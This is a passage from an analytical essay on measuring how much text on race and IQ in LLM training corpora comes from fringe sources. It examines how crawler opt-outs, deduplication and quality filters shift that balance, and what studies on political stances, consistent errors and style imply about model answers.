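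*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* comes somewhat closer to counting text by position. The study counted the positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned Jewish or Arab people. In paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish", 73.2% of these words were positive, compared with 65.7% in those that mentioned "Arab", a difference of 7.5 percentage points. The difference was 4.5 points in New York Times articles, and there was none in Al Jazeera articles. So a subject's treatment can vary by outlet within one corpus, and software can detect this. But counting positive words doesn't identify what a text claims, since an author who argues that East Asians have high IQs for genetic reasons might use many positive words about them.

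### Corpora that anyone can search

Researchers can now count text on race and IQ without downloading a corpus. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine for training text that covers C4 and three other open corpora, 5 trillion tokens in all. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of "race and IQ" are next to one another in this list, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary. The program finds the first and last occurrences and calculates the count from the distance between them. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

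Infini-gram now also indexes the training data of OLMo 2, a model family whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training text. According to *API Endpoint*, the guide to Infini-gram's public interface, that index holds 4.6 trillion tokens. Xu (2025) presents a more compact version, Infini-gram mini, which indexes 83 terabytes of internet text. Its own *API Endpoint* lists seven monthly Common Crawl snapshots from January to July 2025, each with at least 2.3 billion documents, and a filtered corpus called DCLM-baseline. A count in the raw snapshots would help test the first link of the hypothesis, that fringe text is the majority on the web, and a count in DCLM-baseline would help test the second, that the majority survives filtering. For news alone, Infini-News lets users restrict a search to articles crawled in 2026. What's In My Big Data, a toolkit by Elazar and colleagues,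 can also search corpora and measure how much of their text is duplicated.

So far, published uses of these tools do not seem to include a count of texts by the position they take. Infini-gram mini, for example, searched web crawls for leaked test questions and found up to 74.2% of one set of school mathematics problems. That is much easier than counting by position, because a leaked question has known wording, while the hereditarian claim can be phrased in thousands of ways.

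Even a good count could cover only open corpora and public web pages. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, note that Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, and therefore much of social media. They also quote OpenAI's description of the training data for the open-weight models it released in 2025 as "trillions of tokens, with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge". Nobody outside the company could calculate any subject's share of the data from that description.

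### From search terms to labelled documents

The choice of search terms could determine the result. A search for "race realism" would find mostly text by advocates and their critics, while a search for "achievement gap" would find mostly text by educators, so the list of search terms needs to include both vocabularies.

A researcher could check the list of search terms against documents whose subject is already known, such as those in Bird and colleagues' bibliographies of hereditarian work and its critics. Suppose a corpus held 500 fringe and 500 mainstream documents, and the terms matched 90% of the fringe ones but only 60% of the mainstream ones. The search would return 450 fringe and 300 mainstream documents, so the fringe share would appear to be 60% when it was actually 50%. Bibliographies of scholarly work would not show how well the terms match forum posts, so the researcher would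 also need a sample of those.

Infini-gram can search for combinations such as "race" or "racial" together with "IQ" or "intelligence", and by default counts them only where they occur within 100 tokens of each other. Such a search finds more documents than a fixed phrase, but it also finds articles about intelligence agencies and the presidential race. When a term has more than 50,000 matches, the engine estimates the total from a random subset. According to the guide, a combination of common words can then return zero even though documents with both words exist. Infini-gram mini accepts only single phrases and is case-sensitive, so "Race and IQ" in a headline needs its own search.

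The next step is to identify the documents that contain the matches. A forum thread that repeats "race and IQ" thirty times produces thirty matches, so a researcher who samples matches at random is thirty times as likely to pick that thread as an article that uses the phrase once. The simplest remedy is to list every matching document once and sample from that list. Infini-gram can return each document's number, text and full length in tokens. Its guide does not list web addresses among the results, so the researcher may have to look these up in the original corpus to identify the outlet.

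*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), citing Elazar and colleagues, reports that over half of the documents in widely used training mixtures have at least one duplicate. Mirrored encyclopedia articles and reprinted journal papers could inflate the count for either side. A researcher who wants to know how much each side has written should count each text once. But a model learns from every copy the developer leaves in, so a measure of its training data should include them all. It makes sense to publish both figures, and to record each copy's outlet before deleting any.

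People then have to read a sample and give each document two separate labels, one for its outlet (fringe, mainstream or unclear) and one for its claim (hereditarian, environmental or neutral). Inferring the claim from the outlet would save work but mislabel some documents. *A Weakly Supervised Classifier and Dataset of White Supremacist Language* used a similar shortcut when it treated text from white supremacist sites as probably white supremacist. The data inevitably included many off-topic posts with no ideological content. Stormfront, for instance, has a section called "Computer Talk". After removing outliers and taking a sample, the study trained its classifier on 118,842 of the 4.3 million posts.

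Human labels are not perfectly reliable either. *Detecting White Supremacist Hate Speech using Domain Specific Word Embedding* (2020) reports a Cohen's kappa of about 0.61 for a set of Stormfront sentences that people had sorted into hate speech, other speech and sentences to skip. A kappa of 0 means the labellers agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they agreed perfectly. If two people would agree on half of the sentences by chance, a kappa of 0.61 means that they agreed on about 80%. Claims about race and IQ are probably harder to label, as the many disputed articles in Woodley of Menie and colleagues' recount suggest. It would help to have labellers from both camps and to publish every disagreement.

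With 1,000 labelled documents, a share near 55 or 60% has a margin of sampling error of about 3 percentage points. This may be enough for a single overall figure. A classifier is useful for larger jobs, such as comparing several corpora or tracking the share from year to year.

### Correcting the classifier's errors

Researchers can train a classifier on the labelled documents and use it to label the rest. Stoltz and colleagues recommend small, open models for this, partly because other researchers can rerun them. A company may alter a closed model without renaming it, so a later team could get a different count from the same documents. Stoltz and colleagues also cite Chae and Davidson, who trained models to recognise whether social media posts supported or opposed particular politicians and found that performance tended to improve with more labelled examples. Telling a hereditarian article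 from a reply to it is a similar task. However well a model does on standard tests, Stoltz and colleagues insist that researchers still check it against hand-labelled text from their own material.

The researcher tests a classifier for fringe documents on hand-labelled documents that were not used in its training. The test measures sensitivity, the fraction of fringe documents that the classifier labels fringe, and specificity, the fraction of mainstream documents that it labels mainstream.

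The share that the classifier reports mixes correct labels with mistakes:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

The first part consists of fringe documents that the classifier caught, and the second of mainstream documents that it mislabelled. Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

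In a hypothetical example, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 labels 55% of the documents on race and IQ as fringe. The true share is then (0.55 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.75, or 60%. If 600 of 1,000 documents are fringe, the classifier correctly labels 85% of them, or 510, and mislabels 10% of the 400 mainstream documents, or 40. It therefore labels 550 documents as fringe, which matches the observed 55%.

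The correction depends on how accurately the two error rates are measured. If the researcher measured sensitivity on 200 fringe documents, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.90, which would put the fringe share between 56 and 64%. The rates may also differ between kinds of text. A classifier trained on forum posts might miss fringe journals, which look like scholarship, and this would lower its sensitivity in a corpus with many of them. Researchers should therefore label a fresh sample from each new corpus. The formula handles only two categories. To count hereditarian, environmental and neutral claims, the researcher needs a table of how often the classifier confuses each category with each of the others, and has to solve several equations together.

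False positives matter most when the thing being counted is rare. A detector with a specificity of 0.95 would flag 5% of pages even in a corpus with no hate speech. Luccioni and Viviano's three figures are all close to 5%, so without their detectors' error rates on web pages, it is hard to tell how much of the flagged text was hate speech.

### Documents, tokens and quotations

Fringe sources can supply most of the documents in a corpus but less than half of the text. To continue the invented example, suppose the 600 fringe documents average 900 tokens each, since many are forum posts and short articles, and the 400 mainstream documents average 2,700. The fringe documents then contain 540,000 tokens and the mainstream ones 1,080,000, so fringe sources supply 60% of the documents but 33% of the tokens.

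Token share is usually the better guide to what a model is trained on, because the model learns by predicting each token. Document share is also valid, and a count should report both so that advocates and critics can't each cite only the one that suits them. Researchers should correct for classifier errors separately for tokens, because a classifier may make more mistakes on short documents than on long ones. The choice of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, also affects the totals. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* counts 156 billion tokens in C4, while Infini-gram's tokenizer produces 198 billion from about the same number of documents. Shares should change less than totals, as long as the researcher uses one tokenizer throughout.

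Token counts can also mislead, because not every token in a document is about race and IQ. A 10,000-token essay on American schools may give the subject one paragraph, yet counting the whole essay would add more text than several short articles devoted to the question. One solution is to count only the passage around each match. This is fairly simple with Infini-gram mini, which can return a chosen number of characters on either side of a phrase.

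Quotation is harder to deal with. *A Bootstrapped Model to Detect Abuse and Intent in White Supremacist Corpora* (2020) removed quotations from Stormfront posts before analysing them, and the data shrank noticeably because users quote one another and media sites so much. A Stormfront post may therefore be mostly a newspaper article, with one line added by the user. The study could find the quotations because HTML tags marked them. Training corpora usually hold plain text without the tags, so nothing marks which words are the newspaper's and which are the user's.

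Critics cause the opposite problem, since they have to state a claim to reject it. Turkheimer and his co-authors set out Charles Murray's argument at some length before they explain what they think is wrong with it. A search for typical hereditarian phrases would count their article as support, and a classifier trained to recognise those phrases might do the same. The white supremacist language study included anti-racist text among its training examples so that its classifier would not treat every mention of race as a sign of racism. A classifier for race and IQ would need plenty of rebuttals among its examples for a similar reason.

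The main count should label each document by its author's conclusion. A second count could sort passages that state the hereditarian claim by whether the author endorses, reports or rejects it. Suppose 600 tokens of a 3,000-token critical article describe the hereditarian argument. The main count would put all 3,000 tokens under the environmental claim, and the second would record those 600 as statements of the hereditarian claim that the author rejects. If many critics write this way, a corpus could contain many hereditarian sentences even though most of its documents on the subject argue against them.

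## How crawler access and filters change the balance

Much of what people write never reaches a training corpus, because some sites refuse crawlers or put their articles behind paywalls, and developers delete duplicate pages and filter the rest. Each of these steps raises the fringe share of the corpus if it removes a larger proportion of mainstream text than of fringe text, and lowers it if it removes a smaller proportion. Refusals seem to raise the fringe share and quality filters probably lower it, though nobody appears to have measured either effect on text about race and IQ.

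### Sites that refuse crawlers

Since 1994, website owners have used a file called robots.txt to list which crawlers may fetch which pages. Compliance is voluntary, but Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, follows these rules. A site that blocks CCBot therefore drops out of new Common Crawl snapshots and any corpus that developers build from them.

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades outlets for accuracy. Among sites with a working robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Between September 2023 and May 2025, the share barring CCBot rose from 4.8% to 48.3% among reputable sites and from 1.0% to 3.1% among misinformation sites.

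A site can also block a crawler by returning an error to any request that carries the crawler's name. The two groups differed less in this kind of blocking. About a quarter of each group blocked ClaudeBot, a crawler run by the AI company Anthropic, while 18.0% of reputable sites and 10.2% of misinformation sites blocked a second Anthropic crawler. Misinformation sites are therefore less open to crawlers than their robots.txt files suggest. The study did not test this for CCBot.

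If outlets that write about race and IQ behave like these news sites, their refusals raise the fringe share. But much of the relevant text is elsewhere, such as in journals, university pages and personal newsletters, and ordinary sites rarely refuse AI crawlers. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in five Central European countries and found that between 0.70% and 3.82% had opted out of AI training. Popular sites did so 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest.

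Many of those opt-outs came from the companies that host the sites. When a platform opted its customers out by default, 60 to 95% of their sites carried the opt-out, but when owners had to switch it on, at most 2.1% did. Whether a crawler can collect a small newsletter probably depends more on the host's default than on the author's views. If a newsletter platform changed its default, it could remove much fringe text from crawls at once, along with any mainstream text it hosts.

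Opt-outs also have little effect on text that crawlers have already collected. The 2019 snapshot behind C4, for instance, predates most publishers' blocks on AI crawlers. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) found that leaving out publishers who had opted out by January 2025 barely changed the overall make-up of a training corpus. Models trained with and without that text had about the same general knowledge but differed in their knowledge of veracity.

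A small change to the whole corpus can be a large change for one subject, especially if few reliable sites cover it. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) describes a set of factual questions, many so obscure that only a few websites answer them. Dropping every question whose reference pages belonged to publishers that used the AI controls of Google, OpenAI or Anthropic cut the set by 30%, from 2,664 to 1,855. More sites cover race and IQ than cover most of those questions, so the loss of any one publisher should matter less.

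Paywalls are harder to assess because there seem to be no comparable figures. A crawler without a subscription usually collects only the abstract of a journal article or the first paragraphs of a news story. OpenPsych's journals are free to read, and advocates who want a large audience have reason to publish openly, though some newsletter writers reserve posts for paying subscribers. Paywalls therefore probably raise the fringe share, and the increase is larger when measured in tokens than in documents because an abstract still counts as a document. They also affected snapshots from the years before publishers began to bar AI crawlers.

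### Duplicate pages

Developers usually remove near-duplicates, pages that differ only in details such as a headline or a menu. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) lists this among the standard steps in building a corpus. Typically, software breaks each page into short overlapping runs of words, compares the runs, and keeps one page from each group whose runs mostly match.

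Deduplication lowers the fringe share if fringe sites repost one another's articles more than mainstream sites do. They may well do so, but newspapers also print the same agency reports, and many websites copy Wikipedia. Without a count of copies on each side, it is uncertain whether deduplication raises or lowers the fringe share. It also doesn't remove repetition in new words, so if an advocate makes the same argument in a fresh post every week, all of those posts stay in the corpus.

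Deduplication can also change which outlet a text appears to come from. When American Renaissance reposts a journal article, the software may keep either copy. If the journal's own page is behind a paywall, the repost may be the only full version the crawler collects.

### Blocklists and toxicity filters

C4's blocklist removes every page that contains any word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, the list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. The filter removes forum threads full of slurs, which lowers the fringe share. But like the word list that Luccioni and Viviano used, it usually misses hereditarian essays written in measured prose with tables and citations.

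The blocklist does remove some measured prose by accident, because it includes the word "sex". Psychologists often report that they adjusted their results for age and sex, and one such phrase removes a paper, whatever it concludes. The blocklist took out about 8% of documents but 21% of tokens, so the pages it removed were nearly three times as long as the average page. Long pages are more likely to include a listed word, which put full journal articles at greater risk than short posts. It is therefore hard to tell whether the blocklist lowered the fringe share overall.

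Some of C4's simpler filtering rules probably lowered the share of fringe text. They deleted lines without closing punctuation and pages with fewer than five sentences, and so removed short, carelessly punctuated forum replies more often than edited articles.

A toxicity filter uses a model trained on examples of abusive text, so it can partly account for context and should remove insults that a word list misses. Nobody appears to have tested how toxicity filters treat a calm essay about average test scores. These filters probably lower the share of fringe text by removing forum posts, while keeping most text from fringe journals and magazines.

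### How a quality classifier scores a page

A quality classifier rates how closely a page resembles text that the developer considers good. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the classifier that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took 240 million words of reference text, in equal parts from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages that had been popular on Reddit.
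2. They took another 240 million words at random from Common Crawl.
3. A program counted the words and short phrases in each document.
4. A statistical model learned a weight for each word or phrase, positive if it was typical of the reference text and negative if it was typical of the random pages.
5. To score a new page, the model adds the weights of its words and phrases to get a total, s, and converts this to a probability that the page is of high quality: P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

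The developer then favours pages with high probabilities. The procedure does not check whether a page is accurate, so a fringe article can score well if it uses the vocabulary of reference works.

Gururangan and colleagues tested the classifier on articles from American high school newspapers. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, the score rose by about 9 percentage points with each doubling of length, and by 5 points when the author avoided "I", "we" and "you". Pieces about Donald Trump and elections scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. If the same pattern held for writing on race and IQ, a 4,000-word essay would score about 26 points above a 500-word post in the same style. This extrapolates from student journalism, and the measured features explained only a third of the variation in scores.

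They also scored 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085), and with so many articles the test would have detected a large difference. This is the most direct evidence that unreliable text can pass a quality filter if it resembles professional writing. The same should apply to articles in *Mankind Quarterly*, which look like ordinary psychology papers. Such a filter would lower the fringe share mainly by removing forum posts and readers' comments.

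FineWeb-Edu, a large open corpus, is filtered with a different kind of classifier. A large language model scores a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A much smaller model learns to predict those scores and then rates the rest of the web text, and the developers keep pages that score at least 3. The scoring criteria include relevance to school subjects, coherence and clear writing, but not truth. The highest scores are for material that a grade-school pupil could follow. A technical paper on heritability would therefore lose points whichever side it took, and a simple explainer from either side could score higher.

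Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how much style alone affects classifier scores. They told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, keeping the facts and adding none, then scored both versions. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6 or 7% of pages went from failing to passing. The score for one customer's review of a cup of tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76. A fringe author who writes like an encyclopedia therefore has an advantage over one who writes like a blogger, even when they make identical claims. The classifiers also process at most 512 tokens at once, so a long article's score may depend on its opening alone.

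Such classifiers do improve the models trained on the filtered text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) attributes the improvement to the removal of very poor pages, since the remaining pages do not closely resemble the reference text. It also found a classifier that scored shorter text higher, whereas the GPT-3 filter scored longer text higher. Which fringe essays pass may therefore depend on the reference text used for each corpus.

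### What filters remove by mistake

Filters also remove a lot of harmless text, and they remove more of some groups' writing than others'. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* examined the pages that C4's blocklist had excluded and found that only 31% were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics, including legislation on same-sex marriage. The paper also used software that guesses dialect from wording, and found that the blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English.

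Quality classifiers also have a social bias. Gururangan and colleagues found that their copy of the GPT-3 filter gave higher scores to school newspapers from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. Each factor had a modest effect. For example, a doubling of local home values was associated with a score 1 percentage point higher. But together the factors produced large differences between rich cities and poor rural areas.

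The problem persists in newer corpora. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open corpora for African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. It made up 0.18% of documents in the least filtered corpus, RedPajama-v2, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, one of the most strictly filtered. These figures are probably too high, because native speakers who checked a sample from C4 found no features of the variety in many of the documents the software had identified. Thirteen of 16 language, toxicity and quality filters were more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream white English.

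Filtering out African American English probably has little direct effect on the fringe share. A Black psychologist who answers a hereditarian paper in a journal will normally use standard academic English, and a filter should treat the reply like any other article. The larger loss is in everyday writing. Filters are more likely to discard Black Americans' descriptions of their schools or their experience of testing if these are written in African American English, while an outsider's polite essay about their average IQ may pass.

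### What recent open corpora do instead

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* advised developers to stop using blocklists, and several recent open corpora rely on trained classifiers. The classifier that filtered OLMo 2's training data learned to separate general web text from synthetic instructions and popular posts on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, according to *Gaperon* (2025). *GneissWeb* (2025) combines that classifier with a second one, trained partly on pages that a language model had rated as educational. Neither classifier directly tests a page's claims, and both might give a high score to a friendly post explaining the supposed genetic causes of the IQ gap.

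RedPajama-v2 provides lightly filtered text with quality scores, so each user can set a threshold. The light filtering preserves more African American Language, but presumably also more of the forum posts that strict filters discard.

Apertus, an open language model, differs mainly in how its developers handled crawler access. *Apertus* (2025) explains that they collected robots.txt files in January 2025 and removed text from every site that barred AI crawlers at that time, including copies dating back to 2013. They kept text from sites whose files they could not obtain. The removals probably raise the fringe share, because reputable news sites bar crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do.

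### How the steps combine

Access rules and filtering can work against each other, as an example with invented rates shows. Suppose the open web holds 600 fringe and 400 mainstream documents on race and IQ. Access rules let crawlers collect 90% of the fringe documents and 50% of the mainstream ones, which is close to what the robots.txt figures for CCBot would imply. A quality filter then keeps 40% of the collected fringe documents and 80% of the mainstream ones.

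| Stage | Fringe documents | Mainstream documents | Fringe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| After access rules | 540 | 200 | 73% |
| After the quality filter | 216 | 160 | 57% |

The filter removes most of the fringe text, yet the final share is only slightly below the original 60%. The calculation is simpler with the ratio of fringe to mainstream documents, because each step multiplies it:

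new ratio = old ratio × (fringe rate kept / mainstream rate kept)

The ratio of fringe to mainstream documents starts at 600/400, or 1.5. Access rules multiply it by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and the filter multiplies it by 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, which leaves 1.35 fringe documents for every mainstream one. To make the two equal, the filter would have to keep just under 30% of the fringe documents instead of 40%.

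The filter may also keep some kinds of fringe text at much higher rates than others, even if it keeps 40% on average. Suppose that 360 of the 540 fringe documents are forum posts and 180 are academic-style essays. If the filter keeps 20% of the posts and 80% of the essays, 72 posts and 144 essays remain, for the same total of 216. Essays then make up two-thirds of the fringe documents, up from one-third before filtering.

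## What a model learns from text that disagrees

A model's answers about race and IQ may not reflect fringe sources even if those sources supply most of its training text on the subject. Nobody appears to have tested the connection between training text and answers on this subject, but researchers have tested it with political opinions, invented biographies and mathematics problems. In these experiments, a claim's share of the text usually mattered a good deal, as did the style of the text and whether the false statements agreed with one another.

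### The frequency account

On the simplest account, a model gives each claim the probability that the claim has in training text resembling the prompt. If a fraction q of the relevant passages assert a claim, the rest deny it, and the model predicts the assertion with probability p, its average penalty in training is

penalty = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = q.

A chatbot's answers can favor the majority claim more heavily than the model's probabilities do. If a model gives the majority claim a probability of 0.6 and the minority claim 0.4, a program that samples answers in proportion to their probabilities will produce the majority claim 60% of the time, but one that always picks the most likely answer will produce it every time. Many chatbots use a method in between, controlled by a setting called temperature. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and then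 rescales the results to add up to 1, so 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36/0.52 and 0.16/0.52, or about 69% and 31%.

The account also depends heavily on what counts as text resembling the prompt. Suppose 30% of the documents on race and IQ are fringe, and a certain phrase occurs in 20% of the fringe documents but only 2% of the mainstream ones. Out of 1,000 documents, 300 are fringe, and 60 of those contain the phrase. Of the 700 mainstream documents, 14 contain it. So 60 of the 74 documents with the phrase are fringe, or 81%. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

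P(fringe | phrase) = (0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.70) = 0.06 / 0.074 = 0.81

A question that contains the phrase thus resembles mostly fringe text, even though only a minority of the text on the subject is fringe. Another phrase can have the opposite effect. If "achievement gap" occurs in 1% of the fringe documents and 15% of the mainstream ones, it appears in 3 fringe and 105 mainstream documents, so the fringe share is under 3%. Two people who want to know the same thing could get nearly opposite answers from one model because they learned different words for it.

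Other features of a prompt matter in the same way, which is easier to see with odds. A 30% share means odds of 3 to 7, and a phrase ten times as common in fringe documents raises them to 30 to 7. If the question is also in a formal style that is five times as common in mainstream documents, the odds drop to 6 to 7, a fringe share of 46%. (This assumes that style and phrase are independent within each group, which is unlikely to be exactly true.)

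The figures so far sort documents by outlet, but a model's answer contains a claim, so it also matters how many documents support that claim. If 48 of the 60 fringe documents with the phrase support the hereditarian claim, and 7 of the 14 mainstream ones do too, then 55 of the 74 documents, or 74%, support it. A single share for the whole subject would be a poor guide to any particular answer, so a corpus count would be more useful if it gave the share for each common way of asking the question.

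### Political opinions in training text and in answers

The closest test of the frequency account on ordinary training text concerns politics. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared three open model families with the text that developers had trained them on. They looked at eight policy issues, including restrictions on migration and a larger welfare state, and proceeded as follows:

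1. They took random samples of 175,000 to 474,000 English documents from each of four pretraining corpora.
2. Language models sorted the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral, and then labelled the policies that the political ones supported or opposed.
3. For each policy they calculated the corpus's net stance, (S − O) / (S + O), where S documents support the policy and O oppose it.
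4. They had the models agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting advice applications, 2,160 times per statement in varied wordings, and calculated the models' net stances from the answers.

The average correlation between the models' stances and those of the text was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. It was already above 0.9 for the base version of OLMo 3, so post-training can't have created the match. The exception was Pythia, an older model, whose correlation of 0.66 could be due to chance, partly because many of its answers were unusable. The models had their weakest stances on law and order, as did most of the corpora. Ceron and colleagues add that *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), which compared models with open corpora on US Supreme Court cases, also found a strong correlation.

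These correlations support the frequency account less than they seem to. Each is calculated from only eight issues. The pretraining corpora's stances also have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model whose opinions correlate with one corpus would correlate with almost any of them, including those it wasn't trained on. And a high correlation does not mean that a 70% share of the text produces a 70% share of the answers. If a corpus had net stances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 on three issues and a model had 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the correlation would be 1, although the model's opinions were only a quarter as strong. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they found an association and did not show that changing the text would change the model.

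In their count, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all four pretraining corpora, by between 1.66 and 2.55 to 1. If text on race and IQ followed the same balance, the environmental claim would presumably be the majority view. That is a big assumption, because left-leaning authors may write a great deal about the rights of racial minorities and nothing about IQ, as the data void hypothesis would predict.

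### Random errors and one consistent error

In ordinary text, a claim's frequency is hard to separate from its style, source and truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, separated them by training small models from scratch on generated text. The main corpora contain 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one in the same format. A model that only matches frequencies would therefore give the two solutions equal probability.

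In one corpus, each wrong solution contains a random mistake, so the mistakes have nothing in common. In another, a single false rule produces all the wrong solutions to problems of the same type. For instance, a(b + c) might always become ab + c instead of ab + ac. Because these errors follow consistent rules, a model can learn them much as it learns the real rules of algebra.

The usual way to measure whether a model favours correct answers is to compare the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. Krestnikov points out that this is biased. Suppose half of the text gives the correct answer and the other half is divided equally among five wrong ones. A model that matches frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.1, so the correct answer wins every comparison even though correct and incorrect text are equally common. His own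 measure adds up every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …)

On the main corpora, a model that matches frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors could take.

The correct solution had a share of 59.0% against random errors in models with 86 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and 59.4% on a second corpus from a different generator. So training favoured the correct solution beyond its frequency, but only by about nine percentage points. The same models would have scored 77.6% if Krestnikov had compared the correct solution with only the one wrong solution in the corpus.

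Smaller models scored between 18.6 and 44.1% on the main corpus. They spread some probability over wrong answers that never appeared in training, and the measure counts all of it against the correct solution, so these scores do not mean that the models favoured errors.

The correct solution had no advantage over the consistent false rule at any size, and its share ranged from 43.5 to 48.8%. Most of the small shortfall from 50% seems to come from length, because the false solutions were slightly shorter and shorter strings tend to have higher probabilities. Among problems with solutions of equal length, the share was 46.7 to 49.3%.

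Frequency did make a large difference to the consistent errors. In a related set-up with the smallest models, the false solution had the higher probability in 72% of comparisons when it made up 60% of the text, and in 90% when it made up 80%. (The simple comparison is fair here because each problem has only one false solution.)

Krestnikov also trained models on corpora with two or four random errors for each correct solution. He scored these 86-million-parameter models on a wider set of problems than in the main test, so the first row below differs from 59.0%.

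| Random errors per correct solution | Share if the model matched frequencies | Measured share of the correct solution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 6.3 points |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 11.6 points |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 16.1 points |

The correct solution's share fell as errors became more common, but more slowly than its frequency did. Among solutions of equal length, the differences were 7.3, 7.6 and 11.4 points. Krestnikov concludes only that the advantage does not shrink, because its apparent growth is much weaker when length is equal.

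A further experiment suggests that the effect of errors depends on whether a model can predict them. In one corpus, the wrong answers varied from problem to problem, but a digit in each problem determined which wrong answer appeared. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer's share was about 43 to 45%, compared with 54 to 57% when the errors were random. The correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer selected by the digit, and its lower share could reflect less confidence in the correct arithmetic, so the result doesn't show that the models had adopted the false system.

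A consistent error doesn't always do as well as the truth. One false rule altered only the first multiplication in a solution and left the rest correct. Against this rule, the correct solution had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this exception.

### Fringe text that tells one consistent story

Much hereditarian writing resembles the false rule more than the random mistakes, because its authors tend to cite the same heritability figures, the same adoption studies and Richard Lynn's estimates of national IQs, and to reach the same conclusion. If the mathematics results carried over to this subject, and if that conclusion were false, training would do little to correct it. The model's answer would depend mainly on how much of the training text repeated the conclusion.

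Mainstream text could even be at a disadvantage because it offers so many explanations. Suppose 100 documents each give one main reason for the gap in average scores. Forty name genes, and 15 each name poverty, schools, health and unfamiliarity with tests. A model that matches these frequencies, when asked for the main cause, will give genes a probability of 40% and each of the others 15%. Genes are then the most likely single answer, although 60 of the documents disagree. If the model is asked whether genes explain part of the gap, all 60 count towards "no", which becomes the more likely answer. The same splitting biased the comparisons in mathematics, but here it divides the majority.

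Some evidence suggests that the result for consistent errors extends beyond mathematics. Krestnikov consistently swapped the names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on half original and half altered text gave the original paragraph the higher probability in only 46 to 49% of pairs. But the altered paragraphs were longer on average, and hardly any pairs matched in length, so this test is less well controlled than the one with equations.

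These findings probably don't settle what happens with race and IQ. They come from a preprint by a single author, who withdrew three claims from the first version after his own controls contradicted them. The largest models he tested are far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots. Mathematics is also an unusual subject, because the correct rules work on every problem and a model can learn to calculate with them. A model can't use that kind of calculation to work out why two groups differ in their average scores. Measuring whether a model favours the truth also requires an answer key, which both sides of this dispute would have to accept.

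Claims about the world also have more connections with other text than an isolated false rule does. The hereditarian claim bears on genetic ancestry and on the rapid rise in IQ scores during the twentieth century, and the corpus contains text on both subjects by people who weren't writing about race. In one variant, Krestnikov added steps that checked the false rule's results against other kinds of problem. The correct answer then won 71% of comparisons in the smallest models, up from 47%. He did not repeat the test with his better measure, so the result is tentative. If it holds, related text could favor whichever account fits it better, even when less of the text on the subject itself supports that account.

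### Style and named sources

The mathematics corpora gave correct and incorrect solutions the same format, but a forum post and a journal article look very different. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether style affects what a model learns from conflicting text. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two sets of biographies that disagreed on every fact, from birth dates to employers. One set might read like a newspaper and the other like a novel. They then trained LLaMA 2, an older, already pretrained Meta model, on equal amounts of both and checked which version of each fact the model gave the higher probability.

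| Styles in conflict | How often the first style's version had the higher probability |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% |
| Good spelling against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |

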